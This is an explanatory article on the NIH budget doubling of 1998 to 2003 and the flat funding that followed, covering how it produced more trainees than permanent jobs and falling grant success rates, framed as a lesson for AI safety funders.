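# Sudden surges in science funding, from the NIH budget doubling to AI safety

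## What was the NIH doubling, and what followed it?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main medical research agency. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised its yearly budget from about $14 billion to about $27 billion, an increase known as the NIH doubling. Congress then left the budget roughly level for more than a decade while research costs kept rising. Many economists and biomedical scientists blame this sequence for lasting damage to the field, including a surplus of trainees and fiercer competition for grants.

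People who fund AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems) look to the NIH doubling because their field's funding is now growing fast, and they have to decide how quickly to spend without knowing how long the growth will last. NIH's growth stopped abruptly, and researchers have had two decades to study the effects.

### How a grant becomes research

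NIH has 27 institutes and centres. About 11% of its budget goes to its own scientists, according to *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Nearly 82% goes out in grants and contracts, which support more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 universities, medical schools, hospitals and other institutions.

The standard grant to an individual scientist is the R01. The scientist picks the problem and submits an unsolicited proposal. A panel of experts, called a study section, ranks the proposals, and NIH funds as many of the high-ranked ones as its budget allows. A scientist who wins becomes a principal investigator, who holds the grant and runs the laboratory it pays for. Graduate students do much of the hands-on work, alongside postdocs, who have a doctorate and hold a temporary post in someone else's laboratory.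 According to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, most academic bioscientists' careers depend on this grant. A first R01 lets a young scientist stop working for somebody else, and universities often treat its renewal as an unwritten condition of tenure.

NIH's success rate, the share of applications it funds, was about 30% both before the doubling and in 2003, because applications grew almost as fast as awards (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015, *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*). The rate fell once the budget stopped growing.

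NIH commits to most research grants for several years but pays for them one year at a time. Part of each year's budget therefore goes to projects chosen in earlier years, and commitments made when the budget was large come due later regardless of how much Congress then provides.

### Five years or ten

Accounts differ on who chose the pace. Freeman and Van Reenen write that a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, and that the Clinton administration opted for five. But Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat who led the campaign with the Republican Arlen Specter, said in a March 1999 speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999) that the Senate had voted 98 to 0 two years earlier to double the budget over five years. Harkin's version deserves more weight on this point because he was describing a recent vote to the colleagues who had cast it. Some members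 may well have asked for ten years at an earlier stage, but the Senate had endorsed five before the first big increase.

Congress sets NIH's budget annually, so the vote secured no money and supporters had to win each increase separately. The first came in October 1998, a rise of $2 billion, or 15% (The Cancer Letter, *Congress Passes Unprecedented 15% Increase For NIH On Last Day Of Session*, 1998). Five months later, the Senate's draft budget fell short of a second 15% rise. Harkin and Specter proposed to raise the missing $2 billion by stopping tobacco companies from deducting their legal settlement with the states from their taxes. Harkin argued mainly that research would save money. He said that a treatment that delayed Alzheimer's disease by five years would save the country over $50 billion a year, and that research was the way to rescue Medicare, the public health insurance scheme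 for older Americans. He also complained that NIH could pay for only about one in four of the proposals that reviewers had found worthy.

NIH's budget rose 14.1% for 2000. That February, thirteen senators from both parties asked for another $2.7 billion for 2001 in *Senate Resolution 253* (2000). The doubling campaign passed its halfway mark in December 2000, Hollon reported in *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*, and by then President-elect George W. Bush had backed it too. Much the same group of senators asked for a further $3.4 billion in 2001, and the Bush administration requested the final increase in February 2002. Congress settled on $27.16 billion for 2003 almost five months into that budget year, and advocates declared victory, Agres wrote in *Final 2003 funding*.

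Hur and colleagues cite evidence that, despite the votes and speeches, biomedical researchers and especially postdocs did not foresee how large the increase would be or how quickly it would come.

The size of the increase depends on how inflation is measured. In current dollars, the budget rose by 99%. Freeman and Van Reenen put the rise at 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and at 66% by the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the Commerce Department compiles for NIH from the cost of research staff, supplies and equipment. Research costs rose by about 20% over the five years, while consumer prices rose by about 13%. The research index better measures how much work a grant can buy, and every later comparison in real terms looks worse on it. By either measure, the budget grew faster than in the ten years to 1997, when it rose by only 40% after adjusting for consumer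 prices.

### The stop

Before the doubling was complete, The Scientist noted in *NIH Budget Tracks Doubling Goal* that forecasters had recently cut their estimate of the federal surplus from $237 billion to $127 billion, and asked what would happen once the budget had doubled. Senator Harkin's spokesman answered that the senator was concentrating on 2002.

Growth in the NIH budget fell sharply, from 16.5% in 2003 to about 3% in 2004. Freeman and Van Reenen give growth of 2.2% for 2005, a fall of 0.1% for 2006 and no change for 2007. The Bush administration proposed the slowdown and Congress largely went along with it. The Association for Psychological Science, in *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, blamed personalities as well as money. Ralph Regula, a quiet 81-year-old, now chaired the House subcommittee that funds the NIH, after a long line of chairmen who had campaigned for the agency. Specter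 chaired the Senate counterpart, but another committee was taking up most of his time. This is one interest group's reading, though it fits a campaign that had relied heavily on a few senators.

The first year after the doubling was easier for researchers than the headline figure suggests, because the 2003 budget included about $1.4 billion of one-off spending on buildings and anthrax vaccine. A summary of *S. Con. Res. 23* quotes a House estimate that research funding would rise 7.4% in 2004 once that spending ended. Later budgets had no similar one-off spending to free up for research.

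Flat funding keeps a budget level in current dollars, so inflation reduces its purchasing power every year. In 2006 NIH's budget fell by only $34 million out of $28.6 billion, but in real terms it fell by 4.5%. Over the whole period to 2007, Freeman and Van Reenen calculate a real fall of 10.9%, using the research index. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that even in the worst case "people really didn't think that the NIH budget would go below inflation".

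The Congressional Research Service reports a smaller loss for the same years, 8.2% since 2003. Most of the difference comes from 2007, for which the Service reports 2.2% growth and Freeman and Van Reenen report none. The table below uses the Service's series because it is more recent and draws on data from NIH's budget office.

### The budget in real terms, 1998 to 2026

| Budget year | Current dollars | 2024 dollars (research index) | Compared with 2003 | What happened |
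|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7bn | $29.9bn | −40.5% | Last year before the doubling |
| 2003 | $27.2bn | $50.2bn | – | Doubling complete |
| 2007 | $29.2bn | $46.1bn | −8.2% | Fourth year of slow growth |
| 2013 | $29.3bn | $39.3bn | −21.7% | Automatic spending cuts |
| 2015 | $30.3bn | $39.0bn | −22.4% | Lowest point after the doubling |
| 2023 | $47.7bn | $49.4bn | −1.7% | Eighth increase in a row |
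| 2025 | $47.0bn | $45.8bn | −8.8% | Level budget, late grants |
| 2026 | $47.5bn | $45.1bn | −10.3% | Congress refuses a 41% cut |

The table covers only regular budgets and leaves out emergency money, above all from the 2009 stimulus law. That law gave NIH more than $10 billion, which added a third to its regular appropriation for that year, so laboratories went through a second surge in funding.

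Sequestration, a set of automatic cuts across the federal government, took $1.55 billion from NIH in 2013. Together with a smaller transfer to other uses, this left the budget 5% below the previous year's. By 2015, NIH's budget could buy less research than it could in 2001.

How bad that was depends on the comparison. A scientist who blogs at The Finch and Pea calculated that NIH's budget grew by an average of 3.3% a year in real terms from 1971 to 1998, and that by about 2013 it was lower than if that growth had continued. "It's as if the doubling never happened," the scientist concluded. Using the same growth rate with the Congressional Research Service's figures from 1998 onwards, the budget fell below the trend in 2011. A reader of the blog objected that 3.3% is faster than the economy grows, so no government could keep it up forever. That is a fair point, and even at its lowest the budget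 was still 30% above its 1998 level in real terms. But that would have been little comfort to a university that had hired and built for the 2003 budget.

From 2016 to 2023 Congress raised the budget every year, by between 3% and 9%, and almost restored its purchasing power to the 2003 peak. Growth then stopped again. The 2026 budget is slightly smaller than the 2023 budget in current dollars and buys about 9% less, a loss comparable to that from 2003 to 2007. Part of the 2025 dip was due to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which gave NIH extra money for named projects on a fixed schedule. Under that schedule, the extra money fell by $280 million in 2025.

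President Trump's administration asked Congress to cut NIH to $27.9 billion for 2026 and to merge or abolish most of its institutes. Sekar and Angert (2025) estimated, in an earlier edition of *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, that the cut would leave the budget 47.3% below its 2003 peak in real terms. Congress kept the institutes and gave NIH 1% more. The administration also tried to cap grant payments towards universities' overheads at 15% of a project's direct costs. A federal court blocked the cap in April 2025, an appeals court agreed in January 2026, and Congress renewed its own ban on such changes.

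Although the total stayed level, laboratories got their money late. On average, NIH ran about 44 days behind its normal pace in 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026, according to WXXI News in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026). The Congressional Research Service confirmed that NIH still committed nearly all its 2025 money by the end of that budget year, so the harm came from the delay. Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, began planning whom to lay off when his renewal didn't arrive on time. His university lent him the money until the renewal came, two and a half months late.

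A change in accounting had a larger effect on newcomers. In 2025 NIH set aside half of the money it had for new and renewed research grants to pay for projects in full at the start, instead of year by year. Each grant paid this way uses several years of funding at once. NIH estimates that the number of new and renewed grants fell from 10,086 in 2024 to 6,095 in 2025, while its budget shrank by 0.6%. Congress responded by capping upfront-funded awards at their 2025 level.

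Control over individual grants remained in dispute through the autumn of 2026. In September the White House prepared an order to give a board of political appointees a direct role in grant decisions, but dropped it within days after leading appropriators objected (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026).

NIH funding will probably stay level again in 2027. A House subcommittee proposed $47.4 billion. United for Medical Research, an advocacy group, asked for $51.3 billion in *UMR Comments on NIH Funding in House FY2027 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) and warned against "another year of flat funding". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 16 November, with $49 billion for NIH according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. If that sum includes the $1.5 billion that usually goes to a separate health research agency housed within NIH, it almost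 exactly matches the 2026 total. As of 16 November, neither bill had become law.

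## Why did more money leave more trainees than jobs?

A professor who wins a second R01 grant can hire graduate students and postdocs right away, but a new professorship needs a university willing to pay a salary for decades. Extra grant money therefore creates training posts quickly and permanent posts slowly, if at all. When the NIH budget stopped growing after 2003, many of the people the doubling had drawn in were still in training.

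### The accelerator model

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with the accelerator model, which economists first used to explain why companies buy machinery in bursts. A company that expects higher sales buys heavily until it has all the machines it needs. After that it buys only replacements, so its spending on machinery falls sharply even though sales are still high. In their version, scientists take the place of machines:

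K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d) × K(t − 1)

K(t) is the number of researchers in year t, I(t) is the number of newly trained researchers who join that year, and d is the share of researchers who leave each year. A field of constant size needs just enough newcomers to replace those who leave, and a growing field needs more.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and takes in 50 newcomers a year to replace the 5% who leave. Its funders want it to grow by the same number each year until it has 2,000. To get there in five years, the field has to add 200 researchers a year and also replace those who leave, whose number rises as the field grows. The table compares this with doubling over fifteen years.

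| Year | Researchers (5-year path) | Newcomers (5-year path) | Researchers (15-year path) | Newcomers (15-year path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 1,067 | 117 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 270 | 1,200 | 123 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 290 | 1,333 | 130 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 133 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,667 | 147 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 163 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |

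On the five-year path, openings for newcomers fall by about two-thirds in a single year, although nobody has cut the budget and the field is twice its old size. On the fifteen-year path they fall by about two-fifths. Both paths end with 100 openings a year, double the number before the surge. People looking for a post in year 6 are worse off only compared with those who came just before them, but those people's careers were the ones they could see when they chose the field.

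Inflation made the drop steeper for the NIH, whose purchasing power fell by about 3% each year to 2007. If the field in the example shrank by 3% in year 6, it would have room for only 40 newcomers, fewer than before the surge began.

Faster growth also costs more. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that adjustment costs, the costs of changing size such as hiring, training and disruption, rise faster than the change itself. They suggest that opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Many economists model this by squaring each year's change. The five-year path then costs 5 × 200², or 200,000 units, and the fifteen-year path costs 15 × 66.7², or about 66,700. In general, adding G researchers over T years costs G²/T, so a funder who takes three times as long pays a third as much in adjustment costs.

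That result depends on the assumption that costs rise with the square of growth. If they rose in proportion to growth, both paths would cost the same. If the main cost were a fixed charge, a single jump would be best, as Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge in a note. They think a mainly fixed cost is unlikely for a whole research system and cite studies that found high adjustment costs in research spending, but they did not measure the costs in NIH-funded laboratories. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of having the researchers sooner, and in the example the fast path supplies 5,000 more researcher-years over the fifteen years.

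### The training lag

The equation assumes that new researchers are available on demand. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) reports that a biomedical PhD takes a median of more than five years, and that about 70% of new graduates then take a postdoc.

Suppose that each year as many students start a PhD as there are job openings, and that they all graduate six years later. On the five-year path, the field has 1,350 openings while it is growing, but only 250 of its own students graduate in that time, because students graduating then enrolled before the surge. The 1,350 students who enrol during the growth finish in years 7 to 11, when there are only 500 openings, which leaves a surplus of 850 graduates. On the fifteen-year path, the surplus after growth stops is 330.

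This arithmetic works only if laboratories can find other people to hire during the boom, and American laboratories could recruit from abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen report that much of the increase in postdocs during the doubling came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. A professor who wanted another researcher in 2000 could therefore hire one without waiting until 2006 for a student to graduate.

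Recruitment from abroad also weakened the usual check on a surplus, in which a glut lowers pay and lower pay discourages people from joining. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows that the US government's stipends for new postdocs rose steeply during the doubling and then fell in real terms. But Gomez Diaz argues that falling pay cuts the supply of researchers less than it would without recruitment from abroad, because laboratories can readily replace those who leave with people from countries that offer fewer research posts.

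Permanent jobs also grew, but by less than trainee positions. During the doubling, the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13% and the number of postdocs in the biological sciences by 18%, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. By a separate count, the number of principal investigators barely changed. Many of the new university posts were also insecure. Gomez Diaz cites a report that they were funded mainly by grants that can end and were outside the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship.

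### What students responded to

The arithmetic also assumes that students decide whether to do a PhD by looking at the current job market. An economist might instead expect them to consider jobs and pay six years later, when they will graduate, and to allow for the other students making the same choice. Relying on current conditions reflects what economists call cobweb expectations. Farmers who plant according to this year's price can produce a glut next year, and students who enrol according to this year's job market can produce a glut of graduates six years later.

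Blume-Kohout and Clack tested these ideas against each other with national figures for 1999 to 2010. They measured how many students entered biomedical graduate programmes for each recent bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry, so that a large graduating class wouldn't be mistaken for growing interest in research. They compared this rate with pay and jobs in the year of enrolment and six years later. They measured biomedical pay relative to what biology and chemistry graduates earned in other careers.

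Pay affects enrolment, but enrolment also eventually affects pay. To separate the two effects, Blume-Kohout and Clack used the drug industry's research spending three and four years earlier. That spending affects scientists' pay, and they argue that it can affect enrolment only through the job market.

When biomedical pay rose by 1% relative to the alternatives, entry to graduate programmes rose by about 3.4% in the same year, but entry had no detectable relationship with pay and jobs six years later. Enrolment followed the supply of NIH-funded places even more closely. Each additional fellowship, traineeship or research assistant's job that the NIH paid for was associated with about one additional new student that year.

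The test for foresight is weak because it rests on eight yearly observations, so it could easily miss a real effect. Sensible students could also have guessed wrong about the years after 2003, since researchers themselves misjudged the doubling. An earlier study of engineers offers some support, as it found a similar response to current pay. The result for funded places is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on what students believed. Departments with more paid places can admit more students, and the NIH created those places according to its budget for the year, regardless of job prospects in 2006.

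Some of those extra students never finished a PhD, so the number of new PhDs may have grown less than the number of new students. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when the share of students with NIH support rose by 1% in the year a class entered, the number of PhDs six years later fell by nearly 2% relative to the size of the class. Departments may have admitted weaker candidates to fill the places, or students may have left with a master's degree when good jobs appeared. But more support in the third and fourth years of study raised completions. These results rest on only five yearly observations, so they're suggestive at best.

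### Longer stays in temporary posts

A surplus can also grow when people take longer to leave. Hur and colleagues treated the doubling as a natural experiment. They compared the change in biomedical postdocs' time in their posts with the change in other fields, where federal funding had grown much less. Their data covered 3,669 postdocs from the 1995, 2001 and 2003 rounds of a national survey of people with American doctorates.

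After the money arrived, biomedical postdocs had spent about four months longer in their current posts than their predecessors, while postdocs in other fields had spent about two months less. Adjusted for age, family, university and other differences, the gap between these changes was nearly six months. The biomedical postdocs did not publish more papers per person.

The effect varied by citizenship. US citizens stayed about eight months longer but did not publish more papers. Foreigners with permanent residence did not stay significantly longer but published about 44% more papers. Postdocs on temporary visas seem to have left sooner, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hur and colleagues suggest that citizens, who faced no visa deadline, waited in postdocs for permanent jobs, and that professors with money preferred to keep people they had already trained.

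Part of the six-month gap came from shorter stays in other fields. Something other than the NIH could have shortened those stays, such as the technology industry's demand for physicists and engineers. The survey also left out people with foreign doctorates, who made up much of the growth in postdocs. But the finding for US citizens is large, and it fits a labour market in which temporary posts were easier to get than permanent ones.

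Longer stays add to the number of trainees even when no more people enter. Under Little's law, which Gomez Diaz uses in his model of the workforce, the number of people in a stage of training equals the number who enter each year multiplied by the years each one stays. If 20,000 students start a PhD every year and each takes six years, 120,000 are in training at any time. Stretching a three-year postdoc by six months raises the number of postdocs by a sixth. That is close to the 18% rise during the doubling, but longer stays can explain only part of that rise because recruitment from abroad accounts for much of it.

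### How many PhDs each professor trains

Even a field with a steady budget can train far more people than it needs. Richard Larson of MIT and colleagues showed this with a measure borrowed from epidemiology, the reproductive number, which is how many people each patient infects. In academia, it is how many new PhDs each professor produces over a career. If the number of professorships is constant, only one of those PhDs can take the professor's place.

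*Beyond market share*, a study of hiring in anthropology, cites an estimate that only 12.8% of science and engineering graduates will get a tenure-track post, or about eight PhDs for each professor. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that the academic reproductive number in engineering rose by about 0.31 a year from 2006 to 2015, then levelled off. From 2006 to 2021 it averaged 3.7 in civil and environmental engineering and 12.1 in biomedical engineering, the branch closest to the NIH's work.

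Having many more PhDs than professorships isn't a problem if most graduates want to do something else. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite a survey in which 39% of life-science students early in their PhD rated a research professorship "extremely attractive", as did 33% near the end. So perhaps a third of students strongly want a post that about one in eight will get, or one in twelve if biomedical engineering is a guide. There are still too few professorships, but the shortage is smaller than a count of PhDs and posts suggests.

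### Was the surplus already there?

If professors routinely train several times as many scientists as are needed to replace them, the doubling may have had little to do with the surplus. The timing supports this, since the number of postdocs per tenured professor in the life sciences had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, when the doubling had barely begun. In 1998, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, urged universities to restrain the growth of PhD programmes in the life sciences. According to Gomez Diaz, some scientists attacked the advice and others ignored it.

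The number of postdocs grew no faster during the doubling than over the long run. It rose 18% in those five years, or about 3.4% a year. *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science* (Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi, 2014) found that over forty years the number of postdocs with federal funding grew by about 3.7% a year and the number of graduate students by about 2.2%. The number of postdocs also grew faster than the number of tenure-track faculty.

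The ratio of postdocs to professors also seems to have risen more slowly during the doubling. Applying the growth rates from those years to the 1999 ratio gives about 0.80 by 2003, which implies a yearly increase less than half that of 1987 to 1999. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different surveys, but they don't suggest a sudden explosion of postdocs. The share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track posts had been falling for three decades, and Gomez Diaz calls that decline "virtually unaffected" by the doubling.

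Later retirement also reduced the number of job openings. In 1994 American universities lost the right to make professors retire at a set age. Gomez Diaz and Larson estimated that if tenured professors at MIT stayed on for another ten years on average, the institute would hire about 20% fewer new ones. In the accelerator model, later retirement lowers d, the share of people who leave the field each year. If d falls from 5% to 4%, a field of 2,000 has 80 openings a year to replace them instead of 100, whatever happens to its budget.

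The training lag is the best reply to this objection, because a count of postdocs in 2003 would miss most of the doubling's effect. Hur and colleagues report that admissions to biomedical PhD programmes rose by 23% in five years. Those students began to graduate around 2004 and continued to do so for several years. *Decoupling of the minority PhD talent pool and assistant professor hiring*, a study of medical school faculty, also dates an expansion of the biomedical PhD pool to after the doubling.

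By then there were few new research positions for them. The numbers of senior faculty and postdocs had both stopped growing, and the NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their principal investigators. Blume-Kohout and Clack write that since 2006 the number of new PhDs each year had generally exceeded the growth in related jobs, and that starting pay fell relative to pay in other careers. The recession that began in 2007 made the shortage worse, because more graduates stayed in education and older professors put off retirement.

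The doubling most likely added many new PhDs to a surplus that was already growing, and the budget stalled just as they reached the job market. None of these studies measures how much of the later surplus came from the doubling and how much from the older trend. The older trend alone would have made the years after 2003 difficult, though probably less abruptly.

Gomez Diaz built a computer simulation of the biomedical workforce to estimate what would have happened without the doubling. He fitted it to the record since 1970, then ran it again with the five big increases removed. In that run, the NIH budget grows by about 8% a year and overtakes the original simulation shortly after 2009, so the field eventually gets as much money without a sudden surge. But he built in the assumption that large increases use up political support for further ones, which largely accounts for this result. The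 assumption is plausible, given how abruptly Congress lost interest after 2003, but the simulation isn't evidence for it.

### Where the trainees went

Biomedical scientists also work outside universities. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that a certain fraction of scientists do basic research in universities, while the rest work in industry or government, teach, or manage. If the fraction in university research can fall, universities can train far more people than they hire without leaving the rest unemployed.

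In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen put the share for the 2000s at no more than 20% to 30%. The number of biomedical PhDs working in industry doubled between 1995 and 2008, according to Gomez Diaz.

*Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* (Levitt, 2010) tracked people who had won a competitive NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1992 and 1994. Levitt identified 439 of them and used publications, grant records and university websites to find out where 417 were by 2009. About 30% were in industry and 27% were tenured at research universities. Another 20% were doing research in someone else's group or without a senior post of their own. Only 14% had published nothing since 1999, which Levitt treats as having left science.

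The last figure probably overstates the loss. Levitt could identify company scientists only if they published, which they often have little reason to do, so some of the people he counts as gone may have been working in industry. Among the women, 22% had stopped publishing, compared with 9% of the men, and fewer women had gone into industry. Similar shares had become tenured professors (23% of the women and 29% of the men), and that difference could be due to chance.

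Even these postdocs, who were among the best placed in the country, did worse in universities than their predecessors. An NIH study of earlier winners of the same kind of fellowship found that 46% were associate or full professors at research institutions twelve years after their doctorates. That study surveyed only a small subset of the fellows, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the later 27%, but the drop is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

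Industry therefore absorbed many people whom universities could not. How much the surplus harmed them depends partly on what they had wanted. A scientist who spent six years on a PhD and several more as a postdoc, hoping to run a laboratory, may be well paid at a drug company and still regret the years of waiting. The public loses less, because the training is still used in medical research. The loss is larger when graduates take jobs that don't use their doctorate, as Blume-Kohout and Clack say many did.

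The fellows of the early 1990s also benefited from looking for permanent work while the NIH budget was doubling and biotechnology companies were expanding. Between 1994 and 2008 the industry's research budget grew by $39.9 billion, more than twice the NIH's increase of $17.5 billion. Medical schools increased their PhD faculty by 48% between 1993 and 2004, and then hiring stalled. Students who enrolled during the doubling finished their PhDs after that hiring peak. Many were still postdocs in 2010, when Levitt noted that drug companies had begun to lay off staff and many medical schools had frozen hiring.

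## Why did grants become harder to win after the budget doubled?

Trainees who did become professors needed an R01 grant to run a laboratory and, at many universities, to keep their jobs. Their chances of winning one held steady while the NIH budget was doubling, then fell by nearly a third in three years.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
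| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Experienced applicants: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Experienced applicants: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Experienced applicants: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Both groups: success rate | 30.9% | 30.2% | 20.7% |

The figures come from the yearly series in Freeman and Van Reenen and cover the R01 and a few similar grants. Experienced applicants are those the NIH had funded before. A summary in the same paper lists 21.3% as the newcomers' rate for 1998, but the yearly series lists it for 1997.

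Between 2003 and 2006, applications rose by 18% and awards fell by 19%. Either change alone would have cut the overall success rate from 30% to about 25%.

Doubling the NIH budget didn't raise the success rate. The number of awards grew by only 18%, partly because each one cost more. The average new R01 rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. Jeremy Berg, who ran an NIH institute from 2003 to 2011, writes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that many institutes also used the money to start large team projects. He says these awards often cost several million dollars each and kept success rates from rising to a level that might have caused political trouble. The NIH therefore had some control over the rate while its budget was growing, and it lost most of that control when the growth stopped.

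### Grants already promised

The NIH usually pays for a grant one year at a time, so it starts each year with about three-quarters of its grant money already committed to existing grants, by Berg's estimate. Any change in the budget therefore falls on the remaining quarter.

Suppose an agency's grants all last four years and cost the same, and its budget supports 400 of them at once. In a normal year, 100 grants end and 100 begin. If the budget grows by 10%, the agency can support 440 grants, and since 300 are still running, it can start 140. The next year, 340 are still running. If the budget then loses 3% of its purchasing power, the agency can support 427 grants, so it can start only 87. New awards fall by 38% because the budget grew once and then shrank slightly.

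Berg built a fuller model on the same principle, in which grant costs rise with research prices and applications depend on the previous two years' budgets. It reproduces the sharp fall in success rates after 2003, and its predictions correlate with the actual rates at 0.83. But he fitted the part that predicts applications to the same historical data, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The model also predicted a large rise in applications from 2022 that had not appeared by 2024.

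### Why applications kept rising

R01 applications stayed at about 22,000 a year from 1999 to 2002, then jumped by 24% in two years. Almost half of the jump came in 2003, when the budget was still growing fast and success rates had barely moved, so worse odds can't explain that part. More likely, the professors and laboratories that universities had added during the boom were now ready to apply.

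After 2003, worse odds gave scientists a reason to apply more. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a small model. Let p be the chance that a proposal succeeds, V the value of a grant to the scientist, and c the cost of writing a proposal. A first proposal is worth writing if pV is greater than c. A second one helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth writing if

p × (1 − p) × V > c

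Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying for it. A star scientist with a 95% chance of winning gains little from a second proposal, because it helps only if the first fails. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10, or about half the effort of writing it. If that scientist's chance drops to 60%, the second proposal is worth 2.4 times the effort. A scientist whose chance drops below 10% stops applying, because even one proposal is no longer worth the effort.

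Worse odds can thus raise or lower the total number of applications, depending on how many scientists start to hedge and how many give up. Freeman and Van Reenen think hedging increased after 2003 because many former stars could no longer count on winning. The model allows at most two proposals and assumes that a scientist's second is as good as the first, but it fits the data. Successful applicants for new grants submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Gomez Diaz adds that each extra proposal lowers everyone's odds, which gives other scientists a reason to write more.

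More people were applying too. From 2003 to 2006 the number of applicants per year rose by 15%, while applications per person rose by only 3%. The yearly count exaggerates the growth in the number of people applying, because a scientist who fails one year and tries again the next is counted in both. Five-year counts avoid most of this problem. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, reports that about 60,000 people applied for NIH project grants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while the number who won one stayed at about 27,500.

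Bigger grants can also attract more proposals. In 2001 the White House budget office complained that researchers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most other basic science in American universities, spent too much time writing proposals. In response, the NSF made its grants larger and held down their number, so that each scientist would need fewer. Between 1997 and 2006 the average grant grew by 72% and the number of grants by 13%, but the number of proposals grew by 58%. The success rate fell from 30% to 21%, and winners were writing more proposals than before. Online submission had made applying easier, so the larger grants were probably only part of the cause.

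### More attempts for each grant

Scientists can revise and resubmit a rejected proposal. Of the newcomers who won an R01 in 1998, 61% won with their original proposal, but by 2007 only 28% did. The share who needed at least two revisions rose from 10% to about 31%. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that the extra rounds delayed projects by perhaps a year.

Those percentages describe winners. For all applicants, including established scientists proposing new projects, the chance of winning at the first attempt fell from 17.0% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2007. For renewals it fell from 40.2% to 25.2%. The drop in renewals was worse for existing laboratories, because a failed renewal can leave a professor unable to pay staff.

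Reviewers had more work as well. The study sections that judge proposals handled 3.3 R01 applications for every award in 2003 and 4.8 in 2006. Many reviewers were also spending more time on their own proposals. Study sections save time by setting aside the weaker half of the applications without a full discussion, but that does not help them choose among the best. Bourne (2013) argues in *The writing on the wall* that a proposal ranked in the 20th percentile is often as good as one in the 10th. When the NIH can fund only proposals near the top, small differences in score decide who gets a grant, and chance plays a larger part.

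The evidence on researchers' time is thinner. Gomez Diaz quotes Robert Siliciano, an HIV researcher at Johns Hopkins, who told a Senate panel in 2007 that he used to spend about 30% of his time applying for grants and now spent about 60%. He was testifying about how the lack of money was affecting research, and his laboratory may not have been typical. But the rise in resubmissions makes it very likely that proposals took up more time across the field. The next section covers whether the competition also made scientists more cautious.

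Winning a first grant gave scientists only a few years of security. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first major grant from the NIH's infectious disease institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had not won another. Those who had won again applied more often and to more of the NIH's institutes, which suggests that persistence helped. They had also received better scores on their first grants, so ability explains some of the difference. Scientists tended to drop out four to five years after their first award, when the money ran out. The NIH had found the same timing among scientists who won first grants in 1989 and 1997, so the doubling didn't create this risk.

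### What universities built

Universities added to the competition by planning for a budget that would keep growing. Some saw the doubling as a chance to join a higher tier of research institutions, according to a book extract by the economist Paula Stephan reprinted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here*. They expanded with gifts, state and local money, and borrowing, and hired faculty and research scientists, many of them on soft money, meaning salaries paid from grants that can end instead of from the university's own funds. Gomez Diaz cites press reports that universities built laboratories before their scientists had won the grants to run them.

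Once a university had borrowed for a building, it needed grants to fill it, and it pressed its scientists to apply. Professors on soft money needed grants to pay themselves as well as their staff. By Stephan's figures, the average yearly budget of a typical grant rose from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009, partly because scientists were charging more of their own salaries to their grants. Rising graduate tuition and the cost of equipment and supplies also contributed. As grants grew, the NIH could afford fewer of them.

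Federal rules encouraged universities to expand in this way. The NIH pays a university overheads on top of a project's direct costs, which Wahls puts at roughly 50 cents per dollar. At that rate, a university that charges $100,000 of a professor's salary to a grant receives $150,000. If it pays the salary itself, it spends $100,000 and receives no overheads. It can also recover some of the cost of new buildings through overheads. Under these rules, Bourne writes, institutions would be "crazy not to invest scarce funds in buildings rather than people".

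These incentives existed long before 1998. The NIH budget grew by about 9% a year in current dollars between 1970 and 1998. Bourne, a pharmacologist who held NIH grants for nearly forty years, thinks universities had come to depend on growth well before the doubling. Five years of 15% increases made that dependence harder to give up.

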